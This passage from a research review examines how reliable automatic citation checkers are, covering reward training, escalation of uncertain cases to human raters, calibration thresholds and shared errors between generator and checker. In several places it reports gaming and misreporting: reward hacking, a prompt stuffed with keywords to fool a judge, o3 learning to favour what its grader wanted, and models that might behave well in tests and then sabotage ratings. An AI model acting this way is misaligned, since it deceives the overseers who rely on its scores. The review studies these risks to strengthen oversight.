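Developers already use such rewards. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one for training research agents. A model reads each claim with its cited snippets and scores it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the model decides it doesn't need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a similar reward, but its prompt defines a statement as fully supported if a snippet backs "most information" in it. Under that rule, the aspirin advice described earlier could earn full marks even though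 its quotation contained nothing about the twelfth week.

Training with a reward like this typically works as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker scores the claims in each answer.
3. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.
4. The updated generator writes new answers, and the process repeats many times.

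The algorithm sees only the checker's score, so an unsupported claim that the checker passes earns the same reward as a supported one. A simple model shows what this can lead to. Many training methods reward the generator but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for an output *y* and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

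$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose generator A is trained with each claim as a separate output, a reward of 1 for a passed claim and 0 for a rejected one, and β = 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of a passed claim over a rejected one by about 55. The measured pass rate rises from 80% to 99.5%, while the true share of supported claims rises from 80% to about 90%. A's developer would get roughly the same result by deleting rejected claims. Training can't improve support much further, because it boosts supported and unsupported claims by the same factor if the checker passes both.

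The result is much worse if another part of the reward favours unsupported claims. Developers usually also reward answers for being helpful or detailed, and an invented detail can be more impressive than anything in the sources. If this adds 0.5 to the reward for each unsupported claim, the measured pass rate still rises to about 99%, but the true share of supported claims falls from 80% to 54%. Someone who looked only at the checker's score could hardly tell the two cases apart.

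How often this happens with citation checkers is unknown. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found that training against a citation or faithfulness checker raised the checker's score without raising human-rated support, or to have ruled this out by comparing human ratings of support before and after such training.

The closest work is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which used five published methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. None of the methods substantially improved the model. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards claims that evidence supports even if they have little to do with the question, and adding more of these claims to an answer raises the reward.

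Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Their results show that the reward has a loophole, but there is little sign that the model learned to use it during training. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, compared with 36% to 46% across all the methods that produced long answers. They also trained the model for only a tenth as long as in the original work, and the reward barely changed.

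Another method, FAITH, had a more obvious side effect. FAITH is meant to improve factual accuracy in general, but its reward was built for short questions with a known answer, and the model learned to give very short answers. The model's biographies were about one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 from the untrained model. Yet it had the highest share of supported claims of any model on this task, at 37%. A score that counts only the share of supported claims can therefore improve because a model writes almost nothing.

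Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims from the trained and untrained models without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, the automatic verifier was right about 97% of the claims it accepted. This is somewhat reassuring, but light training of a small model is a weak test of a checker.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation, although it involved automatic changes to an agent's prompt and no training. The judging model gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimisation software rewrote the prompt to make the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those words. This raised the score but added no meaning. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set of examples the researchers had used to tune it, but only 52% of the time on the full set.

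There is also evidence that training can teach a model to aim specifically at satisfying its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that, over the course of one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the model increasingly favored what it believed the grader wanted over what users or developers wanted.

Using people to supply the reward would not remove the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that models can learn to please human evaluators instead of doing the task. It is more important to keep the final test separate from the reward. Human raters are useful for this because developers can't easily consult them millions of times during training. A second automatic checker that nobody trains against would give some of the same protection, as long as it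 doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

### Three checkers that failed a test set in advance

Human labels also let researchers set a pass mark for a checker before they see its results. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GroundedGEO* for product descriptions in AI-powered shopping search. Sellers can easily invent details that make a product look like a better match for a query, so the researchers collected evidence about each product from its listing, buyer reviews and certification registries. A model then judged how well this evidence supported each claim. Its five labels distinguished, for example, between support from an independent source and support from the seller's own statements.

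Two people independently labelled 370 claims from 10 product searches. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83. They disagreed on 41 claims, which were then reviewed again. To pass, an automatic judge needed both a kappa of at least 0.60 with the final labels and a macro-F1 of at least 0.75, and all three judges failed. For each label, F1 combines how often a judge is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 is the average across labels.

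| Judge | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims caught (of 166) | Other claims wrongly flagged (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.21 | 0.25 | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 91 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 136 | 8 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the judges "fail directionally, not randomly", because they passed unsupported claims far more often than they flagged supported ones. Even the best judge missed 18% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagged only 4% of the others. Errors like these don't cancel out over many claims, so a system's measured support rate will be too high. DeepSeek-Flash missed 121 unsupported claims, but for 29 of them it answered that it couldn't tell, and a person could have taken over those cases.

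The test was very demanding, though. The labels the researchers assigned when they built the dataset would also have failed, because their macro-F1 was only 0.69, despite a kappa of 0.86 with the human labels. The judges also lost marks for confusing different kinds of support. On the simpler question of whether the evidence backs a claim at all, the best judge agreed with people on 332 of the 370 claims, a kappa of about 0.79. This is a respectable result for a model that was far from the strongest available. The tendency to pass unsupported claims matters more, because it remains even on this simpler question.

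Entailment classifiers can have a similar weakness. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared their scores for summaries of clinical trials with human ratings in 51 cases. The best score correlated at only 0.30 with the faithfulness ratings. The correlations were weakest on the question that matters most for a support checker, whether a summary contained unsupported claims.

### Reasons to keep people, and the noise in their labels

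In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect people to remain important even once models are better raters, because of people's values and complementary skills and because advanced AI is difficult to trust. They hold this view even though a model was already more accurate than people overall in their own experiment at Google DeepMind.

First, people may catch errors that models miss, even if people make more errors in total. A generator that has learned to exploit a model's weaknesses would also have to fool people, whose weaknesses may be different. This argument applies directly to support checking, but its strength depends on how much people's errors differ from checkers' errors.

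Jain and colleagues point out that human values change, and that an AI system can't know what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. This argument applies less to evidence checking, because whether a passage contains a date doesn't depend on anyone's values. Values do matter when people decide how strict a checker should be, such as whether medical advice should fail because its quotation leaves out one detail.

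Trust is the strongest reason to keep human judgment as the standard when the systems involved are highly capable. Jain and colleagues warn that advanced models might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Such a model could behave well during tests and pass unsupported claims later, so a good test record would offer limited reassurance. People can also deceive, but institutions have long experience guarding against this and very little experience guarding against dishonest models.

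The usual reply is that human labels are too noisy to serve as a standard. Nahum and colleagues found errors in up to 21% of published labels, and the extra judge in the TREC 2024 support study agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original raters. In a newer study by Amatya and colleagues, the two researchers who labelled claims agreed on only 78% of them, while the automatic verifier matched their consensus on 84%.

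In the shopping study, the human labels even harmed honest sellers. Xia and colleagues used each set of labels to lower the ranking of products with unsupported claims. On the 10 searches with human labels, plain and honest descriptions reached the top three 70% of the time before any penalty. Penalties based on the human labels reduced this to 40%, while penalties based on the two Qwen models' labels left it unchanged. The whole drop came from five basic claims about what the products were, which the human raters had marked as unsupported. Xia and colleagues leave open whether the raters made mistakes or applied a stricter standard.

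Noise in human labels will be harder to deal with as checkers improve. Faggioli and colleagues note that if human labels are the standard, nobody can detect when a model becomes better than people, because each time it corrects a human label, the correction will count as an error. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as tasks get harder.

Nahum et al. and the TREC researchers found errors in human labels by having other people reread the disputed cases. Their results are a good reason not to treat one hurried rater as the standard, but a much weaker reason to give up on human judgment, since careful readers with more time could often see what the first rater had missed. A model that perfectly predicted such readers' verdicts would make most of their work unnecessary, but someone would first have to compare its verdicts with theirs.

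People can set the standard without checking every claim. Faggioli and colleagues suggest that people and models judge the same sample, and that researchers compare the results to decide whether the model is good enough. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which tests checkers for use as training rewards, takes a similar approach. People reviewed all 1,248 reference labels, including 378 hard cases on which the judging models had disagreed. If a developer trains a generator against one of these checkers, people will need to label a new sample, because the old one contains only the kinds of errors that the generator made before training.

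## The case for sending only uncertain cases to people

In *escalation*, the checker decides the claims it is confident about, and people decide the rest. This is meant to correct some of the checker's wrong verdicts, whereas checking a sample shows how often the checker is wrong but leaves most of the wrong verdicts in place. Supporters argue that escalation keeps most of the savings from automation and can be more accurate than either the checker or people alone.

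### From a confidence score to a decision

Escalation usually works as follows:

1. The checker gives each claim a verdict and a confidence score.
2. Developers compare the scores with human labels on a sample of claims, and adjust the scores if they are too high or too low.
3. They choose a threshold.
4. The system accepts every verdict with a score above the threshold and sends the other claims to human raters, whose verdicts are final.

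*Coverage* is the share of cases that the checker decides without a human. If the system accepts 850 of 1,000 verdicts, coverage is 85%.

A developer can get a confidence score by using the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, asking the model to state a number, or running the model many times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. Stated numbers are often too high, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns.

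*Calibration* is the match between these scores and how often the checker is right. A perfectly calibrated checker satisfies

$$P(\text{verdict is right} \mid \text{confidence} = s) = s$$

for every score *s*, so 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 are right. If only 70% of the verdicts scored 0.9 are right, the checker is overconfident, and a developer can correct this by treating 0.9 as 0.7.

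Escalation requires scores that are lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A checker that gives every claim a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in choosing which claims to review. The usual calibration corrections don't fix this because, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out, they leave the claims in the same order. Correcting the scores helps a developer decide where to put the threshold, but the least confident 15% of claims are the same before and after.

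Let *c* be the coverage, *u* the checker's accuracy on the claims it would escalate, and *h* the raters' accuracy on those same claims. Compared with using the checker alone, escalation changes overall accuracy by

$$(1-c)(h-u).$$

If people check 15% of claims and get 75% of those right, where the checker would have got 60% right, overall accuracy rises by 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.60), or about 2.3 percentage points. People can therefore improve the results even if they are less accurate than the checker overall, as long as they are more accurate on the claims they receive.

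### Choosing the threshold from human labels

Accepting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of them will be right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this threshold with GPT-4 on a task where the model picked the better of two summaries. Over 1,000 runs with different random splits of the data, the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of the runs.

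Their own method sets the threshold from human labels. The developer first chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable probability that the guarantee will fail, δ. People then label a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main experiments. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the labelled cases above the threshold, *n*, and the disagreements among them, *k*, and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

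$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the highest true rate at which there would still be a probability of at least δ of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements in *n* cases. The procedure keeps the lowest threshold it reaches before the bound rises above α. Here is an invented example with 500 labelled cases and both α and δ set to 10%:

| Threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
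|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The procedure chooses a threshold of 0.85, which gives a coverage of about 40%. It doesn't choose 0.75, where the observed rate is still under 10%, because the sample might have been a lucky one. Allowing for luck makes a large difference. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, results on the summaries met the 90% target in 47.5% of runs. With the full method, they met it in 90.8% of runs, in line with the chosen δ of 10%.

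Formally, if λ is the chosen threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{verdict matches people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

A poor confidence score doesn't break this guarantee as long as disagreement tends to fall when confidence rises, but it does lower coverage. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a better score. They show the judging model a few choices made by one annotator, ask it to predict the next choice, repeat this for up to five annotators, and average the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On one set of chatbot answers, the new score reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

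The experiments sent uncertain cases from a small model, Mistral-7B, to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, rather than to people. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. On answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the system had a target of 85% agreement with people and gave verdicts on 63% of cases. When GPT-4 had to judge every case, it agreed with people on only about 78%. The method made the accepted verdicts more reliable but left more than a third of cases undecided. People found these cases harder too. In a sample labelled by several people, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90% on the others.

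All of these were preference judgments, not evidence checks. The mathematics still applies to evidence checking, since it only requires that a verdict either matches the human label or doesn't, but the coverage figures don't carry over. They depend on how well a particular model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones on a particular task. The guarantees may also be less reliable for a checker that has to choose between full, partial and no support, rather than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that, as judges choose among more candidate answers, disagreement no longer falls reliably as confidence rises, so guarantees of this kind become unreliable.

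### An average can hide the dangerous errors

The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted verdicts and may not hold for a particular type of claim. When unsupported claims are rare, even a checker that confidently passes everything can meet a 90% target for overall agreement, so such a target gives little protection against false passes.

A developer can set a target for catching unsupported claims instead. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* describes how to do this for citations. People first identify *n* unsupported citations, and the developer sorts them by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the developer sets the threshold at the score in position

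$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. With 99 unsupported citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of being low enough to flag.

This met its targets of catching 90%, 94% and 98% of unsupported citations when the new citations resembled the labelled ones. The labelled examples were easy, though, because the unsupported ones paired a statement with the wrong passage from the same paper. The checker gave these an average support score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a harder set of scientific claims that people had labelled as unsupported. The threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37% of the harder set. Setting a new threshold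 with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

### Why a new generator needs new labels

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new generator breaks this assumption even if users keep asking the same questions. Suppose 5% of the verdicts above the threshold are wrong for the old generator. The new one makes fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones, which the checker confidently passes. The error rate above the threshold could rise to 12% while the confidence scores look the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only unlabelled data from it.

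In practice, a threshold sometimes still works on a new generator. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The accepted verdicts still met the target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a judge's scores on one system's answers, then applied that calibration to four other systems' answers to the same prompts. The average scores were still accurate for three systems but were 0.31 too high for the fourth, which its developers had told to be unhelpful. The correct scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well calibration against human labels would transfer.

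These results suggest that ordinary differences between generators may do little harm, but a generator whose answers score higher than they deserve can do a lot. Training a generator against its checker could produce such answers. Gradual changes can matter too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied fixed thresholds to data sorted by date or source, and 15 of 25 configurations exceeded their error limits.

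The remedy is to label a new sample for each generator. Afrin and Shihab found that even 16 labels from a new task helped. Adjusting scores with those labels did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% when they reused an adjustment from another task. However, most of their judges were small models, and 16 labels are too few for a guarantee like the one in *Trust or Escalate*. With α and δ both at 10%, that guarantee requires at least 22 labelled cases above the threshold, even if the checker gets them all right.

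New labels can restore the target error rate, but coverage may fall if the new generator is stronger. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct and search the web when unsure. On questions that required several steps, with an error limit of 20%, the judge Qwen3-14B covered 86% of the answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, but only 53% of those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. With a limit of 5%, it covered 2% and 0%, respectively. Another model supplied the correct labels, and no people reviewed the remaining cases, but the results suggest that if generators improve and the checker doesn't, people may have to read a growing share of the claims, which would reduce the savings from escalation.

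### The Google DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues tested escalation with real raters, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The automatic judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the final one and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the confidence score. If 24 of 30 verdicts were "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.8. Because there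 were only two possible verdicts, the score was always between 0.5 and 1.

The human raters, who came from the online platform Prolific, could search the web but had no help from the model. In the first round, 475 people gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and the majority rating was 80.6% accurate, while the model was 87.7% accurate. In a talk about the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers called this a "sandwich" set-up because the model is better than the raters but worse than experts. Researchers can use the experts' labels to see whether the raters and the model do better together.

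The model's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, which was true for about 85% of the sentences. The raters' majority verdict decided the other 280. In the table below, the figures for the confident sentences are calculated from the published results for the other two groups.

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model's accuracy | Rater majority's accuracy | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
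| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | about 111 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | about 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | about 236 |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the raters were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the model. Using their verdicts there added about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6% of all 1,918, and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain depended on the raters' accuracy falling less than the model's on the uncertain sentences. On the confident sentences the model was about 10 points more accurate, so sending those to people as well would have lowered accuracy. An appendix gives the rater majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but even then the raters would have been about 87% accurate on the confident sentences, still below the model.

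Escalation also saved a lot of work. In the first round, raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence takes about 420 hours for the full set and about 60 hours for the 280 uncertain sentences, if these take no longer to rate than the others.

However, more than half of the model's errors, about 125 of 236, were above the threshold, so no rater saw them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy could not have risen above 93.5%. To find the other errors, people would have to check some of the confident verdicts too.

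The 1.6-point gain may also be somewhat inflated, because Jain and colleagues picked the threshold from the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. The exact threshold wasn't critical, since a range of values below 0.74 beat the model alone. A later round of new ratings at the same threshold gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, so the gain didn't depend on one group of raters. But that round reused the sentences and the model's scores, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new sentences. Two follow-up studies, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), found only limited gains on other tasks.

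The task was also broader than support checking, because the raters and the model had to find out whether a sentence was true and could search the web for evidence. Some of the raters' advantage on uncertain sentences may have come from finding better sources, which wouldn't help them judge whether a given passage supports a claim. But judging a single passage is easier for a person, so raters might also make fewer mistakes. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

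### What reviewers should see

A rater who receives an uncertain case could also see the model's work. The model was less accurate than the raters on these sentences, but it might still have found useful sources. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups.

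| Raters saw | All sentences | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row. Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters over-relied on them and were much less accurate than they were without help. This cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing only the overall verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy.

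Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the model, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of raters without help. This was a weak test of debate, because the model had no training in arguing both sides and the raters had about twice as much text to read as with the next longest kind of assistance.

Raters over-relied on the model's reasoning and verdicts even though they were offered a bonus for getting at least 80% of their answers correct. Warnings that the model could be wrong, which every group with assistance saw, didn't prevent this either.

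For support checking, this suggests that a reviewer should see the claim and the cited passage but not the checker's verdict. Some TREC 2024 raters saw the checker's verdict before choosing their own.

The highest accuracy in the DeepMind experiment came from a further round in which raters saw search results and quotations. The raters' majority answer was correct for 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points higher than with the unassisted raters from the first round, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part and many had already practised the task.

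The final round suggests that practice helped raters a great deal. Individual ratings without assistance were 74.1% accurate on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. With the same threshold, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotations. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Practice alone could therefore account for at least half of the earlier two-point gain. Showing raters everything, including the model's verdicts and confidence, now significantly reduced the accuracy of their individual ratings, to 70.0%. A developer who tests a review screen on new raters would therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

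## Whether the checker misses the same errors the generator makes

A *shared miss* is an unsupported claim that the generator asserts and the checker passes. If the checker passes the claim confidently, escalation can't correct it, because no person sees it. The number of shared misses depends on how accurate the two models are and on whether they tend to make errors on the same claims.

### Why two models might make the same mistake

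Developers train their models on much the same text, so the models learn many of the same things. In the George Harrison example, a generator and a checker that learned his age from the same biographies may both miss that the quotation doesn't give it. If both models learned the same popular misconception, the checker may pass a claim that is false as well as unsupported.

The checker and the generator may be more alike if both come from one developer. Developers often build several models from the same base model, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. If the base model tends to overlook a qualification at the end of a long sentence, models built from it may do the same. A checker can also be more likely to accept a claim when the writing is familiar to it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reviews research in which judging models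 favoured familiar text and the outputs of related models, including "students" derived from the judge.

A checker won't necessarily miss the same errors the generator makes, because writing and checking are different tasks. A model that attaches an incomplete quotation while writing a long answer may detect the omission when it only has to compare two short texts.

### From correlation to shared errors

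Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts. Let $r$ be their error correlation, which is 0 if knowing that one model is wrong says nothing about the other. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

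The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the first term is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Second model's errors that the first catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
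| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The share of false claims that both models accept can't exceed 5%, because the more accurate model accepts only 5% in total. The correlation between their errors therefore can't exceed about 0.69. Shared errors increase tenfold from the top row to the bottom row, although neither model's accuracy changes.

### When one of the models wrote the claim

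Gorbett and colleagues derived the formula for two models that judge the same fixed claims. In oversight, the checker judges only the claims that the generator writes. This selection can make the checker much less reliable than it was in tests.

Suppose a generator could write any of 1,000 unsupported claims, and it writes the 100 that it mistakes for supported ones. A checker tested on all 1,000 passes 50, a false-pass rate of 5%. If the two models' errors are independent, the checker will also pass 5% of the 100 claims that the generator wrote. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the checker will pass about 25 of the 100, because its mistakes are concentrated on claims that the generator also got wrong. Its false-pass rate in use is then about 25%, five times the rate in the test. At the maximum possible correlation, all 50 of the checker's errors fall among the 100 claims, so the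 rate is 50%.

The example assumes that the generator writes an unsupported claim only when it mistakes the claim for a supported one. Generators also write unsupported claims for other reasons, such as a training reward for detail, and a checker may catch those more easily. But the correlation itself may be higher when one model wrote the text, a possibility that Gorbett and colleagues raise but do not test.

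A developer can measure the checker's false-pass rate on a labelled sample of the generator's own claims without knowing how strongly the two systems' errors correlate. That rate already includes the effect of any shared errors. Comparing it with the rate on other generators' unsupported claims shows whether the checker is especially likely to miss this generator's errors.

### How similar models' errors are

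Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure that corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

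Nine models then judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, using only their own knowledge to decide whether each answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

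Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. This is worrying for the oversight of capable systems because it suggests that the errors of a strong generator and a strong checker may overlap more than those of two weak models, even if the strong models come from different companies.

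*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a separate analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Sharing a developer modestly raised agreement on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. On the second set, where the models' designs were public, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. On the first set, accuracy mattered more than the developer, and each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points. Some apparently unrelated models also made nearly identical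 errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The model used as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Shared errors could also explain why Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with people in the TREC 2024 comparison.

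Neither experiment involved cited evidence, though, and multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the similarity because they include tempting wrong answers, which people would also choose more often than chance. A support checker is given the relevant passage, so it has less need to rely on knowledge from training.

### Tests with a model's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to a generator paired with a checker. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each judge accepted answers overall and how convincing each model's errors were to all the judges.

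All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases, so a second attempt by the same model was not very independent of the first.

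In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 70% of a model's answers are right, but 80% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answers it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

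More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little. Similarly, if a generator reviews its citations before answering, the remaining errors would be the ones its own review missed.

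These tests concern whether an answer is correct. The nearest evidence on support is in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which studied models that fill in missing facts in a database. Judges decided whether each addition was strictly faithful, a question close to support. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 approved 33.7% of its own additions, while Qwen2.5-7B approved only 14.1% of the same ones. When Qwen had written the additions, Qwen was the more lenient judge, so a general difference in strictness can't explain both results. However, the comparison used no human labels that could show which judge was right, and the two models differ greatly in size.

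*User as Code* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and judged the answers in two tests of long-term memory, and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged them all again. On one test, agreement between the two judges (kappa) was between 0.89 and 0.97 for every system, and Claude was only slightly stricter. The two judges ranked the systems in the same order on both tests, but this is weaker evidence because Gemini wrote the answers for every system, so any favouritism would have raised all the scores together.

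No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested same-family generators and checkers on citation support against human labels. Researchers could adapt the medical-image design by having several models write cited answers and every model check every claim. People would have to label which claims are supported, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a raw difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. The key measure would be how much more often each checker passes unsupported claims from its own family than from other families.

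### How FACTS Grounding handles favouritism

FACTS Grounding is a public leaderboard from Google that tests whether long answers stay within a document supplied by the user. Google's models compete on it, so using a single Google judge would be a problem. The first version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges and averaged their scores. The paper reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

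Averaging the judges' scores reduces this kind of bias. If one judge gives its own model three extra points and the other two give none, the final score rises by one point. Favouritism was also small compared with other differences between the models. For instance, GPT-4o rated all three Gemini competitors above itself on the public questions.

Averaging the judges' scores does much less to correct errors they share. If all three judges pass an ungrounded response, its average grounding score is still full marks. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on responses that people had labelled, and chose the best prompt for each judge. Even with those prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. All three would pass about 8% of ungrounded responses if their errors were independent, and 32% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The published results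 don't show how much the errors overlapped.

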